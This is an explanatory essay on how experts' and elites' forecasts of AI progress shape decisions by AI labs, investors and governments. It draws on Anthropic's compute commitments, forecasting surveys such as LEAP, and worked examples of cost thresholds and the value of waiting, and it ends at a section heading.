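# How expert and elite beliefs about the future of AI shape the decisions of governments and investors

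## Whose beliefs about AI's future matter, and what are they about?

Expert and elite beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) are what influential people expect AI systems to be able to do, how soon, and with what consequences. They matter because many decisions about AI are made years before anyone can check the forecasts behind them. A government that restricts chip exports today is betting on what those chips would have made possible, and a fund that buys into an AI company is betting on its revenue in the 2030s. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, describe how expert forecasts of human-level AI shifted within five years from mid-century toward the near term.

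Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to act on such a forecast at the start of 2026. Its revenue was running at roughly $10 billion a year and had been growing about tenfold annually. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had to decide then how much computing power to have in 2027. He explained his reasoning that February in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, enough to justify a $1 trillion order for computing power. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would leave the company bankrupt if it had placed the larger order. He therefore planned for hundreds of billions of dollars, and accepted some risk of having more customers than Anthropic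 could serve.

That risk materialised within months. Amodei said in May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter, or about threefold in three months (Fortune, 2026). The company ran short of compute and turned to a rival, Elon Musk, for more. By the autumn its commitments were far larger. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in Anthropic's share prospectus. Anthropic must pay much of that regardless of usage, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. A November amendment put all purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch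 to 2045* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the obligations due in those twelve months, so revenue must grow to cover them.

### Five beliefs that people run together

Amodei gave Patel separate estimates for when the technology would arrive and when it would make money, which a phrase like "he has short timelines" lumps together. He put 95 to 99% on getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a 50/50 hunch that it would take one to three. He thought trillions in revenue could follow in one year, or two, or at a stretch five. Anthropic limited its order for computing power mostly because of the uncertainty about revenue.

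A *timeline* is a person's or group's estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive, ideally given as probabilities over a range of years. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Superintelligence* means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and *transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Diffusion* is the spread of a working technology into use across firms and agencies.

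Not everyone uses these words this way, so a forecast date is hard to use without a definition. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related terms. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 69 years apart from the median date for the full automation of labour. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can sensibly plan for the cloud from below, but once the mist thickens they may argue about whether they are in it. Some of that argument has already begun, and the essay mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* that would already call the leading models AGI.

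A decision about AI can rest on several separate beliefs. One concerns how capabilities will grow, including how quickly systems would keep improving once they match people (researchers call this "takeoff"). Another concerns diffusion, or how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and history and recent experience suggest different speeds. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

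Beliefs about how dangerous AI will be do not follow from either of these. A person can expect superintelligence soon and think it will be easy to control, or expect it late and still fear it.

Beliefs about who will lead are messier because people disagree about what leading means. The most obvious meaning is having the best model, whether the leader is a country or a company. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 book Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that in past technological revolutions the advantage went to the countries that spread a technology widely through their economies, whether or not they had pioneered it. An official persuaded by Ding would presumably put money into adoption at home. An official who thinks everything depends on who builds superintelligence first would care much more about chips and stolen secrets.

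Finally, people disagree about whether policy can change any of this. At a *New York Times* DealBook panel in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on training frontier models, and the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Their dispute is about enforcement, so a better estimate of when AGI will arrive would not settle it. Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, describes a related disagreement in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). Some people around her fear that a halt to AI development might last for an extremely long time. She thinks this is unlikely, and that regulating too little is by far the worse mistake.

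Because these beliefs are separate, two people can share a timeline and want opposite things. Paul Christiano, a researcher on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), said in November 2026 that on the current path there was a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms until their models and research secrets are safe from theft, since otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving. Amodei's timeline is about as short, though for somewhat less powerful AI, but he was ordering compute to build more capable systems. Their positions seem to differ because of their beliefs about the danger of continuing and the value of stopping, and only a little because of their timelines.

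People with different forecasts can also agree on policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a probability of more than 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, a researcher known for longer timelines, gives it about 20%. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they agree that either probability is high enough to demand a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty.

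### Who holds the beliefs, and what they control

The leaders of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have the most direct power because they choose what to train, how much compute to buy and what to release. At Anthropic, for example, the expectations of perhaps a dozen people affect how the company spends several hundred billion dollars. Under its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake.

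Lab staff have less formal power, but they can leave. Amodei and his co-founders worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when they left and started a competitor.

Investors decide whether a lab can raise money and at what price, but they do not necessarily get a say in what it does next. Anthropic's offering of 825 million shares, at an estimated $70 to $78 each, would raise roughly $58 billion to $64 billion, yet the buyers together could not outvote the founders. Investors do have influence over the next round of funding, and over the cloud companies and chip makers whose own shareholders must tolerate the building programme.

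Academic researchers design many of the tests that others use to measure AI progress, and governments draw on them for expert panels, though they control neither money nor model releases. Economists do similar work on the spread of AI, and their estimates of growth and employment feed into budgets and interest-rate decisions. Professional forecasters, who make explicit predictions and track their accuracy, have influence only through the attention they receive, which is considerable. Sarma and colleagues observe that a few timeline models, typically the work of one team or even one person, shape expectations across research, industry and government, although nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them.

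Elected politicians pass laws, approve budgets and appoint agency heads. Officials then write the export rules, test models and buy systems for the state, often with considerable room for judgement. Less visibly, advisers control which forecasts a minister hears about and in what form, and a minister with only ten minutes for the subject may well be given a single number.

The groups overlap, and the overlaps may matter as much as the groups. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, now runs a research organisation, and has recently joined OpenAI's board. These roles have given him chances to influence both an AI company and a government agency. But people who share a belief can still make different decisions. Sarma and colleagues give the example of an official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but disagree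 about how to act on it, because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

### Belief or motive?

All of this assumes that people act on what they say they believe, and that assumption is the main difficulty in the subject. A stated belief may cause a decision, justify one already made for other reasons, or just be useful to the speaker. Anthropic's case could be any of the three. Amodei may have ordered compute because he expects geniuses in a data centre. But Anthropic owes $900.9 billion and is selling shares, so it also needs the public to expect rapid growth, and an optimistic forecast from its chief executive helps whether or not he believes it. Forethought worries that ministers who hear that the credible dates span decades will pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears of a 20% chance of an eruption and carries on as if the volcano were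 quiet.

Several kinds of evidence can help to tell these apart, and each has a weakness.

Timing is the simplest test of whether a belief shaped a decision, since a belief that came after the decision cannot have caused it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that in 2019 and 2020 he and a group of colleagues at OpenAI forecast that models would keep improving with more computation and data, and that they left at the end of 2020. He gave this account after the forecast had proved correct. A January 2020 paper on these "scaling laws", which Amodei co-wrote, is better evidence because it shows that he held this belief before he left, though not that he left because of it.

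Private documents (emails, minutes, internal budgets) are valuable evidence of beliefs because their writers had less reason to please an audience. Outsiders rarely see them until there is a lawsuit or an inquiry. A share prospectus is a partial substitute, because securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements. Kahn reported that Anthropic's includes the sentence "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". That is more sober than talk of tenfold growth, although lawyers put such warnings in nearly every prospectus.

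Costly actions look more convincing than words, and Sarma and colleagues treat the hundreds of billions that technology companies spend each year as an implicit forecast. They also explain why that forecast is hard to interpret. The companies spending the most often make the boldest predictions, so their spending and their predictions are not independent evidence. A company may also spend mainly because it fears a rival will get there first, or because it has few other attractive uses for so much cash.

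Patel's interview with Amodei shows how hard it is to infer a belief from a purchase. Patel argued that anyone who really expected a country of geniuses within three years should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029, and that Anthropic's caution was consistent with believing that trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei answered that being wrong by one year would be fatal, and that the industry as a whole was on course to spend about that much. Both explanations are coherent, and we can't tell which is right from the size of Anthropic's order alone.

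In principle, an experiment could test whether forecasts affect decisions by giving randomly chosen officials or investors different forecasts and comparing what they decide. Exercises at RAND in 2024 provide partial evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. But people who expect AGI soon may also differ in other ways, and recommendations in a war game have no real consequences.

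That leaves decisions that go against the speaker's interest. Christiano's call for a pause is a fair example, since a pause would slow a company of which he is a director, though he was speaking as a private citizen. Anthropic's record is harder to classify. Its support for regulation has drawn hostility from officials in the Trump administration, and its support for limits on chip exports to China has led to a clash with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. But Fortune found that a reputation for caution had helped the company win business customers, and export limits plainly hamper its Chinese competitors. Sincere belief and self-interest could both lead Anthropic to take these positions, so the positions are little evidence of which one motivates it.

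### Ways of being wrong

Influential people can be wrong about AI in two directions, by expecting too much of it or too little. Suppose one person predicts that by a certain date AI models will manage tasks that take a skilled human 20 hours, another predicts 2 hours, and the actual figure turns out to be 10. The first prediction is an *overestimate* and the second an *underestimate*. Anthropic underestimated demand in its plan for 2026, but it did not necessarily underestimate the technology.

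*Overprecision* is a separate fault that can occur with either error or neither. It means giving ranges or probabilities firmer than one's record justifies. If a forecaster gives ten ranges with 80% confidence in each, about eight should contain the true value. If only four do, the ranges were too narrow, even if three misses were too high and three too low, with no overall lean.

Readers can take a forecast as more precise than the forecaster intended. As Forethought presents it, Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gives only a 27% chance that it happens by 2028. Summarizing this as "AI by 2030" leaves out nearly all of the information. The essay suggests that most people hear a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing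 has happened.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person calls 100 events 70% likely, about 70 of them happen. Someone for whom only 50 happen is too confident. A single event can hardly test calibration. If November 2027 passes without a superintelligence, that won't refute Christiano, because his own figure implied a two-in-three chance of that outcome. The arrival of AGI is also a single event, and Sarma and colleagues note that no forecast of it has yet resolved. Forecasters can build a record on questions that settle within months, such as scores on a particular test, but those who do well on such questions may not do well on a vaguer question about the 2030s.

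## What do the different groups expect, and why do they disagree?

Published estimates for human-level AI run from 2027 to well past the middle of the century, partly because people are answering different questions.

### A standing panel of experts

The broadest source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in past tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute reweights the public's answers to match the American population, but most of this group had been keen participants in earlier research, so they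 probably still follow AI more closely than most Americans.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts from Wave 8 of its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, assuming it happened, a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

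It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, with even odds only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how uncertain a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree with one another. Their disagreement is clearer in the answers to a 2025 question about the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. The AI proofs of autumn 2026 have since made the question outdated.

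The Forecasting Research Institute has also checked whether the panel's views are changing. In the summer of 2025 and again in Wave 8, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 includes agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the mean forecast rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Of the 264, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% moved down by more than one level. These answers don't show how the panel's forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed.

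Superforecasters have a reputation for being more conservative than subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that in late 2025 the two groups on the panel usually agreed, and that experts tended to expect more progress where they didn't. By Wave 8, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on some questions. One was when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, on a benchmark run by the research organisation METR. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

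Later waves asked about harms and benefits, mostly assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters put this chance at 70%, while the public, which expects less of AI on most of these questions, put it at only 35%.

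Even Wave 10 closed on 7 July 2026, before that autumn's mathematical results. The LEAP figures therefore reflect informed opinion in the first half of the year, and it would be a mistake to compare them with November forecasts as if both groups had seen the same evidence.

### Shorter timelines in and around the labs

Leaders of frontier labs expect much more, much sooner. Sarma and colleagues cite a January 2026 prediction by Dario Amodei that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across multiple fields within one to two years. This prediction was slightly firmer than the hunch he gave Patel a month later. Such statements may be self-serving, though Todd (2026) judged in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that company leaders had recently been only a little too optimistic.

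Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because some people who want AI development to stop have equally short timelines. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect the first milestone in 2027 and give the second a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

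Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was a METR report on the pace of work inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland's group calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extended several trends. A straight-line projection of the models' "research taste" (roughly, their skill at choosing experiments) has AI becoming a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, even without further acceleration. A projection from employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

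The methods roughly agree, but this is weaker support than it looks because several use estimates of current speed from the same company. METR's report is described as the biggest single source, and if its figure is too high, much of the update is no longer justified. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but not its full size. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and calls a plan that works only if the crucial events come in 2027 a bad one.

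The investor Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital ends the list of predictions in his annual *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich doesn't define the term, so nobody can score the prediction a year later.

### Economists expect capable AI and fairly ordinary growth

The most detailed evidence on economists comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and its final sample contained 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted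 finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and region. The policy group came mostly from think tanks, and its answers are a poor guide to what ministers or legislators think.

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take that person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, writes books good enough to win prizes, and does years of research in months or days. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

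Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The AI professionals did not consider the rapid scenario much more likely, and the middle half of them gave it between 5% and 20%. The sample is small and mixes company staff with policy researchers, but it suggests that lab leaders' public forecasts are a bad guide to what the average person in the field believes.

Economists thought moderate or rapid AI progress more likely than not, yet their median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5% both for the years up to 2030 and for the late 2040s, close to the 2.4% average of the previous five years. Even under the rapid scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5% by the late 2040s, while AI professionals expected 5.3%. Economists explained their forecasts mainly by the time new technologies take to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents.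 They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

These medians leave out much of the forecasters' uncertainty. The economists' median forecast was that 55% of American adults would be in the labour force in 2050 under rapid progress, down from about 62% now. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual distributions, the 10th and 90th percentiles were about 45% and 65%. At the low end, tens of millions of people would have left work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median LEAP expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

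Two people can disagree about growth in 2050 because they differ on how likely rapid AI progress is (40% versus 10%, say) or on how much growth it would bring (3% versus 10%). Karger and colleagues asked for both the probabilities and the growth expected under each scenario, so they could estimate how much each source contributed to the disagreement. They found that people disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite.

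I would not take this result as settled, and there is a specific reason for caution.

The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the disputed forecasts extend to 2050. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may expect very different AI over the following twenty years, and the calculation would count that difference as a disagreement about economics.

### How much of the gap is wording?

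The 69-year gap mentioned earlier comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, published in a journal in 2025. The survey is now mostly of historical interest. Its median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, compared with 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, since firms would have to adopt the machines after someone built them. But 69 years is a long time for firms to ignore machines that are better at everything. Respondents probably imagined different things when they read "every task" and "all labour".

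Sarma and colleagues' figures need some care too, because language models drafted most of their review and the human reviewers had to correct invented citations. The published version still gives two definitions of the 2047 milestone: machines outperforming humans at every task, and machines doing most professions as well as a typical human. Karger and colleagues use the first definition for the same survey and give the same date, so 2047 is probably correct for that definition.

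LEAP's first waves also had a wording problem. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. It then reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress according to the average expert. The blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the share of a panel that will choose "rapid" is not the probability that progress will be rapid.

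Suppose a panelist is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of colleagues to call it rapid anyway. That panelist should answer the institute's question with 20%, despite giving rapid progress no chance. Another panelist may give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect everyone to recognise it if it comes. That person might answer 30%, the average over possible futures, or 0%, the most likely result. Readers therefore can't work out from the published number what experts believed about AI. The institute accepted the criticism and revised both the white paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

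Karger and colleagues also asked about an expert panel's judgement, but they asked for the probability that the panel would choose each scenario, which is much closer to the probability of the scenario itself. The same is true of the AGI question in Wave 8. A small distortion remains, because panelists have to predict both when AGI will arrive and when their colleagues will admit that it has. If they expect a long argument about whether it has arrived, they will give later dates than they expect for AGI itself.

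### The disagreement that remains

The groups would still disagree if the questions were better worded. Top-expert-dominating AI, as the AI Futures Project defines it, is at least as capable as LEAP's AGI. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35 to 65% chance before 2028, while the median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. LEAP's price limit, its requirement of a majority vote and the six months of news between the two forecasts explain some of the gap. But Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar level of AI was already 2030 before the METR report. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

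Expert opinion can be sorted into three camps. The first camp, the "scaling maximalists", expects more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, with only incremental improvements to current methods. Their best evidence is the regularity of past trends. For example, the length of software tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a human professional, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They also expect a feedback loop, in which AI that is good at coding and research helps to build its successor. Amodei and the AI Futures Project belong to this camp.

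People in the second camp think AGI is plausible within a few decades but will need new ideas. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan, and has proposed a different design that learns by observation. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Others in this camp would say the 2050s or later. They think a smooth trend in test scores proves little, because the tests may not measure whatever is missing. The scaling camp can reply that when critics name a missing ability in advance, later models tend to acquire it.

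The third camp, the "economic skeptics", expects factories, regulation, the slow reorganisation of firms and political opposition to delay AGI's effects into the 2040s or beyond. Many of them accept that AGI could come soon, so someone can belong to both this camp and the first, as many of Karger and colleagues' economists nearly do.

The camps mostly don't match professions, so a minister usually can't correct for an adviser's background. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within their groups than between them. Discussion doesn't reliably resolve the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially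 about AI after months of structured debate.

Forecasters can also agree for incompatible reasons. In LEAP's fourth wave, panelists gave similar forecasts of company valuations and data-centre construction, but some thought there was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff. A crash in AI share prices would make those who expected more revenue revise their views, while those who saw a bubble would feel vindicated.

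## When does a different forecast call for a different decision?

Some decisions about AI would be the same under nearly any credible forecast, while others would change if the forecast moved by a few percentage points. The difference depends on how much the action costs and how much it would save.

Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L if some event happened. If the event has probability p, the precaution saves pL on average, so it is worth taking when pL is greater than C, which is the same as p being greater than C/L. A $10 billion precaution against a $200 billion loss is therefore worth taking at any probability above 5%. If the precaution works only half the time, it saves half as much on average, so the threshold doubles to 10%.

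Suppose the event is the arrival of AGI by 2039. The median LEAP expert's answers imply a chance of about 20%, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters would give a much higher figure. Despite this large difference, both should pay for the precaution. They might well disagree about a precaution that helps only if AGI arrives before 2028.

### An investor's threshold

The same arithmetic applies to gains. Suppose an investor can spend $100 billion on data centres that will return $1,000 billion if rapid AI arrives and nothing otherwise. The expected return is $1,000 billion times p, the probability of rapid AI, so the investor breaks even when p is 10%. Now suppose the investor also owns a $200 billion business that rapid AI would destroy unless the investor had put money into the data centres. If rapid AI arrives, investing is then worth $1,200 billion more than staying out, so the break-even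 probability falls to 100/1,200, or 8.3%.

Technology executives often make this second argument in public. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the big cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, because a company that holds back may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. It also warns that defensive spending destroys value if the new capacity earns too little. My example leaves out this danger because it assumes a guaranteed payoff once rapid AI arrives. If rivals took the whole $1,000 billion half the time, and the investment still saved the old business, the threshold would rise to 100/700, or 14.3%.

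In the original case, an investor who gives rapid AI a 15% chance and one who gives it 60% should both invest. An investor at 11% should also invest and one at 9% should not, but neither has much at stake by their own estimate. The one at 11% expects to make $10 billion on a $100 billion outlay, and the one at 9% expects to avoid losing $10 billion. A wrong forecast costs far more when the true chance is well beyond the threshold. If the chance was really 60%, the investor who stayed out at 9% gave up an expected $500 billion.

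These calculations hold only if the investor can survive losing the money. Anthropic could not have survived a $1 trillion mistake, so Amodei had good reason to order less than average returns alone would have justified.

### Waiting for better information

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait. Suppose waiting a year would reveal for certain whether rapid AI was coming, and latecomers would earn $700 billion instead of $1,000 billion. An investor who puts the chance at 15% expects to gain $50 billion by investing now. Waiting is worth $90 billion (15% of $600 billion), because the investor spends the $100 billion only if it will pay off. Investing now is better only if the chance of rapid AI is above 25%. If latecomers earned just $200 billion, that threshold would fall to about 11%.

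Economists call this kind of choice a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to companies adopting AI and summarises the main result, which is that a firm should generally demand more than a positive expected return from an investment it can't undo, because being able to wait has value. A small pilot can be better than waiting, since the firm may learn things about its own work that it would never learn by watching others.

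Delay also costs money. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates how much from the number of chips, the hours they sit idle and the hourly rental price per chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, 100,000 chips idle for a month would cost $146 million in lost computing. Someone who expects AI to become much more valuable than rental prices imply should estimate a higher cost.

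Governments also face the problem that many policies take years to put in place. Sarma and colleagues suggest that labour policy can mostly respond to job losses as they appear, but they point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits first need years of legislative and administrative work.

Suppose a government could build a benefits system able to cope with sudden mass layoffs. In this invented example, the system costs $10 billion, takes three years to build, and would prevent $100 billion of damage if AI caused a wave of layoffs. Nobody expects a wave in the first three years. The government can start now, or wait two years for evidence that will settle whether and when a wave is coming. If it waits, the system can't be ready before year 6.

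| Chance of a wave in years 4–5 | Chance in years 6–10 | Expected gain from starting now | Expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | $15 billion | $13.5 billion |
| 5% | 20% | $15 billion | $18 billion |
| 20% | 30% | $40 billion | $27 billion |

In the first row, starting now averts an expected $25 billion of damage for $10 billion. Waiting gives a 15% chance of averting $100 billion of damage for $10 billion, and otherwise requires no spending. In the second row, the total chance of a wave is the same, but waiting is the better choice because five percentage points have moved to the later period. Doubling both chances in the first row strengthens the case for starting now but doesn't change the decision.

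Lead time matters as much as the forecast. If the system took only one year to build, the government could wait two years and still be ready for year 4. In the first row, waiting would be worth $22.5 billion. Irreversibility also matters, because the government can't get its $10 billion back if no wave comes. If the system would save $10 billion in ordinary recessions anyway, the government would gain nothing by waiting.

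The damage may also be irreversible. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best climate policy when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. AI looks closer to the second case, judging by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes capabilities as improving rapidly and evidence about risks as slow to emerge. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

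Waiting also can't reveal every danger, because some appear only when many people use a technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by expanding a technology and by letting time pass, and that may care too little about harm to others. They prove that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately learns, by capping how fast the technology can scale and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Because expansion is irreversible in their model, slowing it now preserves the option to stop later. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, which would be hard when companies in several countries are building the technology.

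### Policies for any timeline, and policies for one

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Some should be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from a quite different technology: technical expertise inside government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capabilities, and forums for international coordination. By contrast, aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense if the timeline is short, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce makes sense if it is longer.

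Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar distinction in March 2025. His "no regret" actions in *What if the timelines are correct?* (Clark, 2025) include independent testing of AI, government monitoring of its economic effects, and investment in chip manufacturing and electricity. He then listed measures that might be necessary if powerful AI was coming in 2026 or 2027 but that people would regret if it wasn't. One was security at AI companies so strict that it would make staff miserable and slow their work. Another was mandatory testing by outsiders before a model's release, which he thought would be extremely costly and could provoke a backlash.

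In the formula, a no-regret policy has a threshold close to zero because its ordinary benefits cover most or all of its cost. Being somewhat useful on every timeline isn't enough to make a policy no-regret, since a government could still spend too much on it, for example by hiring too many evaluation staff.

A policy can also suit every timeline and still depend on some other belief. Clark's list includes more chips and power. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, recommends an indefinite pause on frontier development, and *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) defends the pause partly on the grounds that it works across many scenarios. Both recommendations may suit every timeline, but they conflict because they depend on how dangerous one thinks advanced AI would be.

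Where policies do depend on the date, Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which developments should prompt a review. Their examples are AI that completes multi-week software projects by itself, or that automates more than half of AI research. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, since a model that helps someone design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. But they advise against letting any development trigger a policy change automatically. AI systems had already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

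### How much should the world invest? The GATE model

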